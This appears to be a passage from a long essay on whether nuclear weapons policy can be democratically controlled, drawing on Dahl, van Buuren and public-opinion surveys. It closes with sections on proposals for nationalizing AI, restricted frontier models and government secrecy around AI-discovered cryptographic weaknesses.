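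A bigger gap in Dahl's remedies, at least for nuclear weapons, is that they deal with complexity but largely assume the relevant information is public. He wanted citizens to have the best knowledge available, but much of the best knowledge about war plans, accidents and warning systems was classified. In 1964, a commission of independent scholars could have explained deterrence very well without knowing that Johnson had already given his commanders advance permission to fire.

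Critics have attacked the proposals from opposite directions. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* dismisses them as "so much tweaking" and argues that society should get rid of the weapons rather than adjust to them. That may be right, but people would still need a way to decide whether and how to disarm.

Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that giving such assemblies the power to make decisions would make the political system less democratic. A thousand people who have studied an issue for a year are no longer typical of the public, and everyone else would have to obey people they had not chosen. Dahl avoided most of this problem by giving the minipopulus only an advisory role. But this means a determined government could publish its reasons for rejecting the advice and carry out its original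 plan.

### Is the public any better qualified?

Perhaps nobody is competent to make these decisions. The flu experiment reflects as badly on the public as on experts. If the two are equally good at moral judgement but experts know more about missiles, experts seem to have the better overall claim to decide.

Dahl answered that citizens can use an expert's knowledge without handing over the decision. He quoted the old phrase that experts should be "on tap, not on top". An analyst can tell a minipopulus how many people an attack would probably kill, and its members can then decide whether to threaten one. In theory, experts could instead ask the public about its values and do the rest themselves. But then the public would have to trust the experts to follow the answers, which brings back the problem of virtue.

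Dahl also thought that the burden of proof fell on the guardians. In everyday life, people presume that adults are the best judges of their own interests, and make exceptions for those who cannot look after themselves only after an independent process such as a court hearing. Dahl extended this presumption to government. He argued that every adult should have an equal share in decisions unless some group is so clearly better qualified that it should have complete and final authority. His argument holds even if the public is not wise, as long as nobody has shown that a particular group is wise and trustworthy enough to replace it.

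Shaveko (2024) rejects this reasoning in *The democracy and substantive justice*, and questions the moral basis of universal suffrage because governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That premise is surely true, but the conclusion requires a reliable way to find those people and keep them honest once they have power, and no one who has tried has found one.

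Some direct evidence of the public's competence comes from the political scientist Bruce Russett, who had been the principal consultant on the bishops' letter. According to Paul Warnke's review of *Controlling the Sword*, Russett later concluded from his research on public opinion that people know enough to answer the key questions about national security.

Even a competent American public would have no obvious right to decide for other countries. If a thousand Americans accept a one-in-ten chance of a war that would also kill millions of Finns, they are acting as guardians of the Finns, who cannot vote them out. Dahl held that a democracy must include everyone who is subject to its laws. That rule works well for taxes and prisons, but fallout also harms people who are not subject to the laws of the country that caused it.

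### Authority that voters can take back

Dahl's strongest arguments about virtue apply to rulers whom nobody can remove. American presidents face elections, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon. One could therefore say that voters had delegated nuclear policy in the ordinary way, and that Dahl was attacking a system that did not exist.

Dahl argued that citizens can lose control in practice while elections continue. In a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, he wrote that Americans had handed a small group "decisions of incalculable importance", and that it was far from clear how they could recapture a control they had never had.

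Dahl's charge of de facto guardianship fits secret programmes and launch orders better than it fits nuclear policy as a whole. Voters can take back authority only if they know that officials are using it and can act before the harm is done. By 1957 Americans knew about fallout, could hear experts argue about it and could press their government to stop testing. That was delegation, even if it worked slowly. British voters could not object to Chevaline, the secret missile upgrade, because nobody had told them about it. Everyone knows that the US president can order a nuclear launch, but nobody could undo one. Arms Control Wonk calls any authorised use of nuclear weapons essentially an authoritarian decision, even in a democracy.

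### Openness in front of an enemy

A democracy with enemies cannot discuss everything in public. Citizens can debate the five moral questions without knowing a submarine's position or a warhead's design, but an open moral debate can also help an enemy. If Americans publicly agreed with the bishops that it would be wrong to destroy Soviet cities in revenge, Soviet leaders would have less reason to fear that the United States would do it. Deterrence might then depend on officials being more ruthless than the public, or at least seeming to be.

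Dahl did not solve this problem, but the danger is easy to exaggerate. The bishops condemned retaliation against cities in a published letter, yet they accepted deterrence as an alternative to surrender or unilateral disarmament. The public might also condemn such retaliation and still accept deterrence. An enemy also could not be sure that a president would follow public opinion after an attack, and even a small chance of losing Moscow is a strong reason not to start a war. Van Buuren argues that some of the secrecy and concentration of power in the executive comes from assumptions about what nuclear strategy requires. A government that chose a different strategy could have less of both.

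Speed is harder to reconcile with democracy than secrecy is, because an assembly cannot meet while missiles are in the air. But an assembly could settle some of the rules years earlier, such as whether a commander may fire without the president or whether the country should ever strike first. Eisenhower showed that a government could decide such things in advance when, without telling voters, he gave his commanders written permission to fire.

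### When a technical question stops being technical

Atmospheric ignition looks like the best counterexample to Dahl's argument. Whether burning nitrogen would spread through the air is a question of physics that a vote could not have answered. If ignition was impossible, as Bethe believed, there was no moral judgement left to make.

The physicists could not strictly rule out igniting the atmosphere before the first test, and if there is any chance of a catastrophe, somebody has to decide how small a chance is acceptable. According to Dahl, whether a risk is acceptable depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are, how likely each is, and one's attitude to risk. Physics can help only with the likelihood, so Compton's supposed limit of three in a million was a moral judgement expressed as a number.

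Putting the question to the public in 1945 would have been very hard, because a thousand randomly chosen citizens could not have spent a year discussing the end of the world without revealing the bomb. But they could have set a limit on the risk without hearing about the bomb. In peacetime, a government could ask such an assembly how large a chance of killing everyone is acceptable in any secret project, and for what purpose, much as voters can approve a type of secret without knowing the particular one.

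The scientists would then have to show that their project was below the limit. This would be an improvement on 1945, since there is no record that anyone formally set a limit then. But it would achieve little if the only people estimating the risk were those who wanted to run the test.

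## Whether nuclear weapons can be under democratic control, 1982 to 2026

Dahl thought citizens could regain control over nuclear policy with better information and new institutions such as the minipopulus. Other writers have argued that no such reform could be enough, because nuclear weapons are too fast and too destructive for any public to control.

### Monarchy and despotism

In *Nuclear Weapons and the End of Democracy* (1982), the international lawyer Richard Falk argued that nuclear weapons damage democracy even if nobody ever fires one. A leader with a few advisers can start a nuclear war without any effective check, and has that power in peacetime too.

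The Harvard professor Elaine Scarry made a similar argument in her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy*. She calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. According to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, she thinks the US Constitution placed two restraints on war, because Congress had to declare it and the population then had to be willing to fight it. Soldiers could refuse, as when about 250,000 Confederates deserted during the American Civil War, or when Winston Churchill complained after the First World War that his soldiers would not let him intervene in Russia. Nuclear weapons remove both restraints, since Congress has no time to debate an incoming attack and a launch needs hardly any soldiers.

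Scarry wants every country to give up nuclear weapons. She would also bring back the draft, impeach any president who goes to war without a declaration from Congress, and perhaps have presidents report each year how often they considered using nuclear weapons. She lists nine occasions when presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using them or came close to nuclear war. The public knew about only one at the time, the Cuban missile crisis.

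Her history of Congress is less convincing than her point about soldiers. Congress has formally declared war in only five conflicts, and presidents were sending troops into undeclared ones long before 1945. But she is right that nuclear weapons remove the need for a willing army. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports a June 2025 survey of 750 American veterans and serving military personnel, in which 44% said they would obey an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city and 42% said they would refuse. An army could hardly fight a conventional war if two in five of its soldiers refused, but a nuclear launch needs only a few people to obey.

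The political scientist Daniel Deudney has a more mechanical explanation, which he calls nuclear despotism. Nobody can reliably shoot down a ballistic missile, and it may arrive within minutes of its detection. A government that wants to fire back before it loses its weapons or its leaders must decide almost at once. One person gets the power to decide because there is no time for debate. This emergency power never lapses because an attack could come on any day.

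### Who decides in each nuclear state

Hans Born, Bates Gill and Heiner Hänggi edited *Governing the Bomb*, a 2010 comparative study of the nuclear-armed states. Van Buuren reports that they found that the executive controlled decisions about nuclear use in every state for which they could get information, and that courts had played little part anywhere.

This supports Deudney, because democracies and dictatorships have ended up with much the same arrangement. But the details vary more than his argument implies. An American president can order a launch alone. In France two military officials have to verify the president's order, and in Israel two people have to authorise a launch. India plans to retaliate after a delay, which in principle leaves time to consult more people. So governments have had some choice about how far to concentrate the power to launch.

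### Limits that governments could lift

Van Buuren's 2025 article tries to separate the limits on democracy that governments have chosen from those that come with the weapons. She asks only whether citizens can control nuclear policy, and leaves aside whether the policy is moral. She also assumes, for the sake of argument, that deterrence works and is worth the risk of accidents. Citizens can control a policy in three ways:

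- In the representative mode, they elect leaders, judge what those leaders do and remove them if they disapprove.
- In the pluralist mode, parties, unions and campaign groups put pressure on the government between elections.
- In the participatory mode, citizens take part directly, for example through a referendum or a citizens' assembly.

A policy is under democratic control if at least one of these modes gives citizens real power over it. When one person decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, only the representative mode is still possible.

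Van Buuren points out that the argument from speed applies only to retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. That is long enough to consult some legislators or judges, although a fully public debate might provoke the enemy to strike.

Even retaliation may not have to be quick, since it cannot stop missiles that are already on their way. A large country might fire back to destroy weapons the enemy has not yet used, but a small one might have nothing left to save. According to a British estimate from 1954, ten hydrogen bombs of 10 megatons each could effectively destroy the United Kingdom. For such a country, the main reason to prepare for retaliation is to deter the attack, and submarines that survive it can fire weeks later. Some strategists believe that an enemy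 will hold back if there is any real chance of retaliation. This is called existential deterrence, because the arsenal's existence is supposed to be enough to deter an attack.

If a country waits until after a nuclear attack to respond, the attack might kill everyone with the authority to do so. British prime ministers therefore write "letters of last resort", which submarine commanders open after such an attack. France appears to have an unnamed stand-in somewhere outside Paris. Voters cannot judge secret orders or an official whose name they don't know. Van Buuren sees a paradox in democratic control. Its supporters want an elected leader to decide before the bombs fall, but a decision made that fast excludes everyone else.

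Deterrence also encourages leaders to bluff. Suppose most voters want nuclear weapons as a threat but never want anyone to fire them. A candidate who agrees cannot say so without weakening the threat, and so has to sound like a candidate who would fire them. Voters then cannot tell which kind of candidate they are electing. This undermines control through elected representatives, the only mode of democratic control not already ruled out.

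Secrecy also makes it hard to hold leaders responsible for their decisions afterwards. The US government takes an average of 57 years to declassify a nuclear document, by which time most of the people who made the decisions are dead. India keeps even the cost of its nuclear energy programmes secret.

Van Buuren thinks governments could lift much of this secrecy by relying on existential deterrence. They would no longer need to guarantee instant retaliation or pretend to be willing to fire, and they could publish costs, accidents and past decisions while hiding technical details. But she admits that this takes something close to doublethink, because the public would have to trust its government never to use the weapons while the enemy still feared that it might. A government that could not convince an enemy of its restraint would probably also have trouble convincing its own voters.

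### Limits that come with the weapons

Other limits would remain under any strategy. People can withdraw their support from a conventional war by refusing to enlist or striking in factories. They cannot do this in a nuclear war, because it needs so few people and each exchange of missiles may take only minutes.

Using nuclear weapons against another nuclear power could also destroy the institutions that hold leaders to account. Several democracies have recovered from foreign occupation, but a country that has lost most of its people may never hold another election, and the survivors might not know which side fired first.

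Finally, most of the people at risk have no vote. Van Buuren notes that even if every American and Russian could vote on whether to fight a nuclear war, only about 6% of humanity would have a say. Citizens of allied countries have little more control. In the 1980s the United States secretly replaced nuclear weapons on Dutch territory, even though nuclear weapons had provoked the largest protests in Dutch history. Van Buuren says that countries that rely on another state's nuclear protection have alienated control and cannot reassert it, which is Dahl's distinction applied to a whole nation.

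She concludes that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy, but that governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic than it is. The argument about irreversibility is very strong for a war between nuclear powers. It is weaker when the target cannot strike back, as in 1945, because the attacker's elections and courts survive. The argument about foreigners also applies to conventional wars and greenhouse gas emissions, which harm people who have no vote in the country responsible. By this standard, few important policies are fully democratic. Nuclear war is still the worst case, since a decision made in half an hour could cause people in neutral countries to starve.

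### Control through budgets, elections and protest

One could reply to all these writers that democratic control is usually indirect. Voters do not choose a central bank's interest rates or a general's tactics either. They elect people who decide how many weapons to buy and which treaties to sign, and these decisions affect whether a president ever faces a choice about launching them.

There is good evidence for this kind of influence. Bruce Russett, who thought the public knew enough to judge the main questions of national security, also found that public opinion sometimes changes policy. In his review of Russett's book, Warnke cites Vietnam, where he thinks public opinion moved ahead of official policy and eventually forced the United States to withdraw. In 1985 Congress limited deployment of the MX, a new ten-warhead missile, to 50 in silos, half the number President Ronald Reagan wanted.

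Congress may also influence presidents without voting. A study of tens of thousands of congressional speeches, summarised by National Affairs, found that presidents who use force unilaterally almost always have support from lawmakers, who prefer not to risk blame by formally endorsing the action. This makes presidents look less like monarchs, but voters cannot easily punish a legislator for a decision that Congress never voted on, and a president might have no time to consult lawmakers even informally before a nuclear launch.

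Leaders can shape opinion too. Americans tended to rally behind short military actions that seemed to succeed. They approved of President Gerald Ford's 1975 operation to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship seized by Cambodia, although many American servicemen died and the crew turned out to have already been released.

The best test of indirect control is the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign of the early 1980s. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as a first step towards reducing them. The proposal was simple enough for people to debate without knowing any secrets. In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York, and that year voters supported a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting a freeze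 in May 1983, but the Senate did not.

The nuclear freeze never happened. Reagan opposed it and easily won re-election in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported it. In an essay that year (reprinted in Falk, 2019), Falk argued that American voters had lost much of their ability to turn a mandate for reducing nuclear risks into policy, because national security officials had too much control over that policy. He thought most of the peace movement failed to see this and was pursuing remedies that could bring only nominal results.

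Falk was too pessimistic about what followed. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how to divide the credit between the protesters and Gorbachev, but Reagan certainly had political reasons to show that he wanted arms control. Like the campaign against nuclear testing, the Freeze suggests that a public movement can affect what governments build and negotiate. The Freeze proposal did not mention who could order a launch, and the movement had no effect on that.

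### A survey about bombing Iran

More democratic control would not necessarily mean more restraint. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) tested this by giving a representative sample of Americans a modern version of Truman's choice in 1945.

In July 2015 each person read an invented news story in which the United States had imposed sanctions on Iran for violating a nuclear agreement, and Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people. The story did not mention that the same number died at Pearl Harbor. American troops had invaded, 10,000 of them had died and the fighting had stalled. The president could continue to Tehran, where about 20,000 more Americans would die, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering.

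Across three groups, the researchers varied the weapon and the number of civilians it would kill. A fourth group could also choose a peace deal that let Iran's supreme leader keep a spiritual role, much as Japan's emperor had kept his throne. *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (The National Interest, 2017) reports the results for the first three groups, and *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports those for the fourth.

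| Proposed strike | Civilians killed | Alternatives | Preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | Ground war | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | Ground war | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | Ground war | 47.7% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | Ground war or peace deal | 40.3% |

About 59% said they would support a president who ordered either nuclear strike, whether or not they preferred it themselves. This explains why Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that 60% would approve of killing 2 million Iranians, although fewer than half preferred that strike.

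The most disturbing responses came when people were offered a peace deal that would have ended the war without the invasion or the bomb. 41.1% chose the deal, but almost as many still wanted the nuclear strike. A wish to save soldiers' lives cannot explain that preference. Some wanted revenge, and most of those who favoured nuclear weapons thought the Iranian people were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government.

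These answers look very different from what Americans now think about Hiroshima. According to Preble, only 28.5% of people asked in 2015 supported dropping both bombs, while 31.6% preferred a demonstration and 14.4% would not have used the bomb at all. Americans are apparently much less willing to support nuclear attacks when they look back at a war with a country that is now an ally than when they imagine a war with an enemy.

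### Replications and critics

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated part of the experiment with 2,500 Americans and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They asked about saturation bombing of a city, so the closest comparison is with the conventional strike that 67% had preferred. When people had to state a preference, 57% chose the bombing. This fell to 46% among those who were first asked whether attacking civilians was wrong. When people could say in their own words what they would do as president, only 34% wanted to strike the city, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*. Nearly half rejected both options and wanted to negotiate, withdraw, bomb only military targets or never have started the war.

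Some of these people were avoiding the dilemma, since a president cannot choose never to have started a war. But real presidents have more than two options, and Truman had several. Knowing the law also seemed to matter. Of those who knew that deliberately attacking civilians is illegal, 45% chose the bombing, compared with 72% of those who did not know this. But people who know the law may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that teaching it would change anyone's mind.

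A later experiment gives some reason to doubt it. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, Sagan and Valentino (2025) showed people arguments against using nuclear weapons and replies to those arguments. Most of the arguments had small effects that the replies could reverse. The exception was a warning that using nuclear weapons might encourage America's enemies to use them later. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, that warning still reduced support after people had read the counterarguments, while legal and moral arguments reduced it much less.

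The newest replication, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), surveyed 2,957 Americans in 2024 and varied how many American soldiers would die in the ground war. When the story did not mention American deaths, 13.8% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, compared with 50% when it predicted 40,000 American deaths. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8% to 35.9%.

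Overall, about 70% of the choices were for continuing the ground war. One cannot tell how much of the large difference from 2015 comes from a change in public opinion, because most versions of the new story put fewer than 20,000 soldiers at risk. The participants were also paid volunteers, better educated than average and chosen to include equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

Support also depended on which options people were given. When one group could first choose only between the ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million civilians, 27.6% chose the strike. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. One participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain", but hated thinking this way.

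This matters for presidents too, because military planners draw up the options they see. Whoever writes the list can make an attack look moderate by listing it beside a worse one. An adviser could influence a president this way without hiding anything, much as Dahl's property owners controlled their meeting.

### Polls on sole authority

Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons, according to polling cited in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), which also notes that members of Congress have proposed limiting that authority for first use. In March 2026, only 27% of adults had much trust in President Trump to make the right decisions about nuclear weapons, according to AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone* (2026). But people can distrust a particular president without objecting to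 sole authority, and their answers might change after an election.

In the survey of veterans and serving personnel, only 32% wanted the president to keep unilateral authority over nuclear weapons, while 47% would allow nuclear use only in "limited and extreme circumstances" and 21% would never allow it. These answers do not separate who should decide from when the weapons may be used, since someone could want the president to decide alone, but only after a nuclear attack. Of those who wanted limits, 44% would require approval from someone besides the president.

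UMass Amherst also reports that support for sole authority fell 10 points during the two weeks of the survey, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The researchers divided the period into three phases. If these were about equal in size, each included only about 250 people, and a 10-point change could easily be due to chance.

Public support for a check on the president's war powers does not guarantee that one exists. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, Smeltz, Kafura and El Baz found in *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran* that most Americans thought such strikes needed approval from Congress. Earlier attempts to pass laws restraining the president's war powers had failed.

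### What surveys cannot show

The Iran surveys are good evidence that a president who ordered a nuclear strike might have a lot of public support. They are much weaker evidence of what informed citizens would decide, because each participant read a short story alone and answered within minutes. Nobody could ask why the planners expected the strike to end the war, hear from an Iranian or find out what had happened to the people of Hiroshima.

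A minipopulus would spend a year on such questions. Its members might become more cautious, or they might conclude that the bomb was the least bad option. The 2025 experiment comes closer to a debate, because people read arguments on both sides, but they could not question anyone or argue with each other. Sagan and Valentino say that their 2015 survey could not recreate the urgency and emotion of a real war, which they think would make people more willing to kill civilians. Carpenter and Montgomery expect a real debate about law and morality to have the opposite effect, and no survey can settle which pair is right.

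The surveys also do not compare citizens with the people who now decide. When American officials faced the real version of this dilemma, they chose to bomb two cities, and their successors approved war plans that would have killed more than 200 million people. If many citizens would make a similar choice, that weakens the hope that democracy would bring restraint, but it gives no reason to think that guardians would do better.

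### Agreeing on the rules of secrecy

Both elections and citizens' assemblies need information that governments keep secret. In 1999 the political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed making some of that secrecy democratic by having the public openly debate the rules about what officials may hide. His idea resembles Pozen's point that voters can approve a type of secret in advance. According to van Buuren, Thompson considers secrecy acceptable only if people can discuss what officials are keeping secret and the officials eventually publish it.

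A secrecy rule for nuclear weapons might protect warhead designs and submarine routes, but not estimates of civilian deaths or the existence of predelegation. It could also require disclosure much sooner than after 57 years. Congress passed the 1946 Atomic Energy Act in public, so that law met part of Thompson's standard, but few citizens could have guessed how much it would keep secret.

Van Buuren thinks this approach fails when leaders are bluffing. If voters openly agreed that presidents could lie about being willing to fire, enemies would learn that the threat might be a lie. That is a real problem, but it affects only secrets about leaders' intentions. A government could keep its intentions ambiguous and still publish the cost of a missile or the history of an accident.

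Making sure that officials obey the rules is harder. A citizen who cannot read a classified file cannot tell whether it contains a bomb design or evidence that the bomb is unsafe. Inspectors or a committee of legislators could check on the public's behalf, but they would need access to everything, the right to report violations and some independence from the people who want the weapons. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had a legal right to information, often wanted more weapons itself.

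## Proposals for state-run AI and what is now kept from the public, 2023 to 2026

In 1946, after the Army had already built and used the bomb, Congress passed a law that nationalized the atomic energy industry and set its secrecy rules. No government has taken over AI in this way. A few private companies build the most capable systems. While that work continues, people are arguing about who should own the systems and what the owners should have to reveal.

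Many of these companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Superintelligence would be much better than people at all of it. Adam Thierer, who opposes government ownership, notes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people were already discussing nationalization in the period after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT.

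### From a forecast to an official recommendation

The best-known version of the idea came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security. OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI would soon automate AI research and that superintelligence might arrive before the end of the decade. He predicted that the US government would respond by starting its own programme, which he called "The Project", by 2027 or 2028.

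Aschenbrenner expected the companies to merge more or less voluntarily and work for the government much as defence contractors do, rather than be seized outright. The main researchers would move to a secure site. He also expected Congress to pay trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a coalition of democracies to join in. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that none of this had happened by 21 May 2026, although many of the essay's technical forecasts were doing well. Some of the deadlines have not yet passed.

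On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation. MeriTalk quotes its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission was worried about competition with China and wanted the Pentagon to prioritise the programme, but it did not say how much Congress should spend. The Washington Times (2024) said the programme would be modelled on the secret wartime crash project. The recommendation was public, so members of Congress could debate the programme before funding it, whereas in 1944 almost no members could debate the Manhattan Project.

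The Trump administration compared its AI efforts to the Manhattan Project but did not adopt proposals for state-run AI. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race to develop AI "Manhattan Project 2". That November, Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission and comparing it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy, which had inherited the nuclear weapons laboratories, to combine government supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The Genesis Mission is a public programme for using AI in science and does not put the government in charge of the companies that build the most capable models.

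### Gladstone AI's plan

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, made the most detailed attempt to work out what a government superintelligence project would involve. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers, former special forces soldiers and constitutional lawyers. They treated a system of contracts as a possible alternative to government ownership of the companies.

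Harris and Harris were mainly concerned with spying. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. People inside the companies told them that other states regularly stole model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system and are needed to copy it. One former researcher said the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". The Harrises concluded that China's government may at times know more about OpenAI's most advanced work than the American government does. There is a precedent for this, since in 1945 the Soviet government knew more about the atomic bomb than almost anyone in Congress did. But most of the Harrises' evidence comes from anonymous interviews, so outsiders cannot check it.

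Part of the published plan is secret. The Harrises write that a key aim of the project must be to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilise the international situation, but they black out their description of these capabilities. They also randomised the length of the blacked-out passages so that nobody could guess the words from the spaces. Readers can see that the proposed project has a strategic purpose beyond research, but they cannot judge whether that purpose is good.

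The Harrises want democratic oversight of superintelligence. Because it would concentrate power, they call for mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" to stop any one person or group from using it unchecked. This is an odd model, because the American nuclear chain of command lets one person order a launch. They also admit that superintelligence may be impossible to control, in which case it would matter much less who was in command.

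### The threat against Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's AI. The company would not drop its limits on using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president designate goods as critical and require businesses to accept government contracts for them. Fortune called this "a sort of soft nationalization", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

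The department chose a different penalty, designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and offered a contract to OpenAI. About 950 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse the same two uses. Unlike the Chicago scientists who petitioned Truman in 1945, they could publish their objections at once, because the dispute was about how to use the technology and no secrecy law covered it.

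While answering questions from the public that week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not think nationalization very likely on the current course. The company's head of national security partnerships said that even if OpenAI built AGI, its contracts would not oblige it to give the Defense Department access. That may be true, but the threat to Anthropic had just shown that the government could try to compel a company that relied on the terms of its contract.

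By June the discussion also covered public financial stakes in AI companies. Thierer reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large AI companies, and that senior officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or part of their profits. A government that owned shares would not necessarily learn more about dangerous research, because shareholders do not usually see it.

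Other writers disagree about whether the government should go further:

- The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. In Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they propose national laboratories to develop the models, under Congress's oversight, and public utilities to run the data centres.
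- The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to nationalize the companies now and pay their owners nothing, using the Defense Production Act as the lever. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues that a dangerous technology is in the hands of a few untrustworthy people and that the public cannot see what they are doing with it.
- Thierer opposes both outright ownership and softer forms such as equity stakes, because officials would then choose which firms and technical ideas to support. He prefers general taxes and regulations.

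### Models that the public cannot use

Companies usually test a new model before releasing it, so their staff know what it can do before anyone else does. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted access to some of their strongest models after announcing them. Anthropic considered its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. It first gave access only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies, then added another 150 organisations on 2 June, according to Fortune (2026). In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limited its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

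These are shallow secrets, since the public knows that the models exist and roughly why the companies have restricted them. The restrictions may make people safer, because the partners can find and fix weaknesses in their software before criminals get the same tools. But each company still decides who gets this early protection.

On 2 June, Trump signed an order on frontier models, the most capable AI models. The resulting framework lets companies submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its release, according to Goryachev (2026) in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. He adds that the framework's capability threshold is classified. If so, outsiders cannot tell how capable a model must be before the government wants to see it, or whether a company that did not submit a model should have.

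### The week of the encryption warnings

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December are a good test of these arrangements. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing their progress with the administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google briefed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared that China would steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

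VandeHei writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This fits their statement that they had found weaknesses but that there was no immediate threat. Suppose, for example, that the best known way to break a code takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and a new method cuts this to 2⁹⁰. The new method would be about 275 billion times faster, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need 39 years. If someone then made the method another 1,000 times faster, the same machine would need two weeks.

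On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newest encryption standards. It had already shown the work to outside cryptographers and the government, and it published the findings so that others could examine them.

On Wednesday, three federal agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to newer encryption, and told them to remove several older methods, some of which are widely used to protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken or weakened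 these methods, and that it was unclear whether the warning was related to Anthropic's announcement two days earlier.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. Bitcoin fell sharply. The companies did not explain until Saturday that the weaknesses had nothing to do with the lattice research. An official told reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

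Partial disclosure therefore caused some confusion, though much less harm than a published method for breaking codes might have. It also came with practical advice. In June, Trump had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish changing their encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to do so by mid-2027. A bank or hospital using the government's dates can see that the people who know the most plan to finish years earlier.

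The months of silence may also have done harm, because anyone who sent sensitive information over the summer could not take the new weaknesses into account. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. It is hard to work out how long the silence lasted, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries as well as their methods. Withholding the methods makes it harder for attackers to copy them. Publishing the dates might reveal something about how fast the work went, but it would also let outsiders judge whether the warning came too late.

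### A review that few people knew about

In the same article, VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says it is not entirely clear why officials keep it quiet.

This comes from one reporter, who does not name the models or his sources. He calls the policy smart and proactive, so he had no obvious reason to make it sound sinister. If he is right, the government was stopping some AI models while voters had little idea of it. That would reassure anyone who feared that nobody was checking, but voters could not ask whether the NSA was too strict or too lax, or whether an intelligence agency should be doing the job at all.

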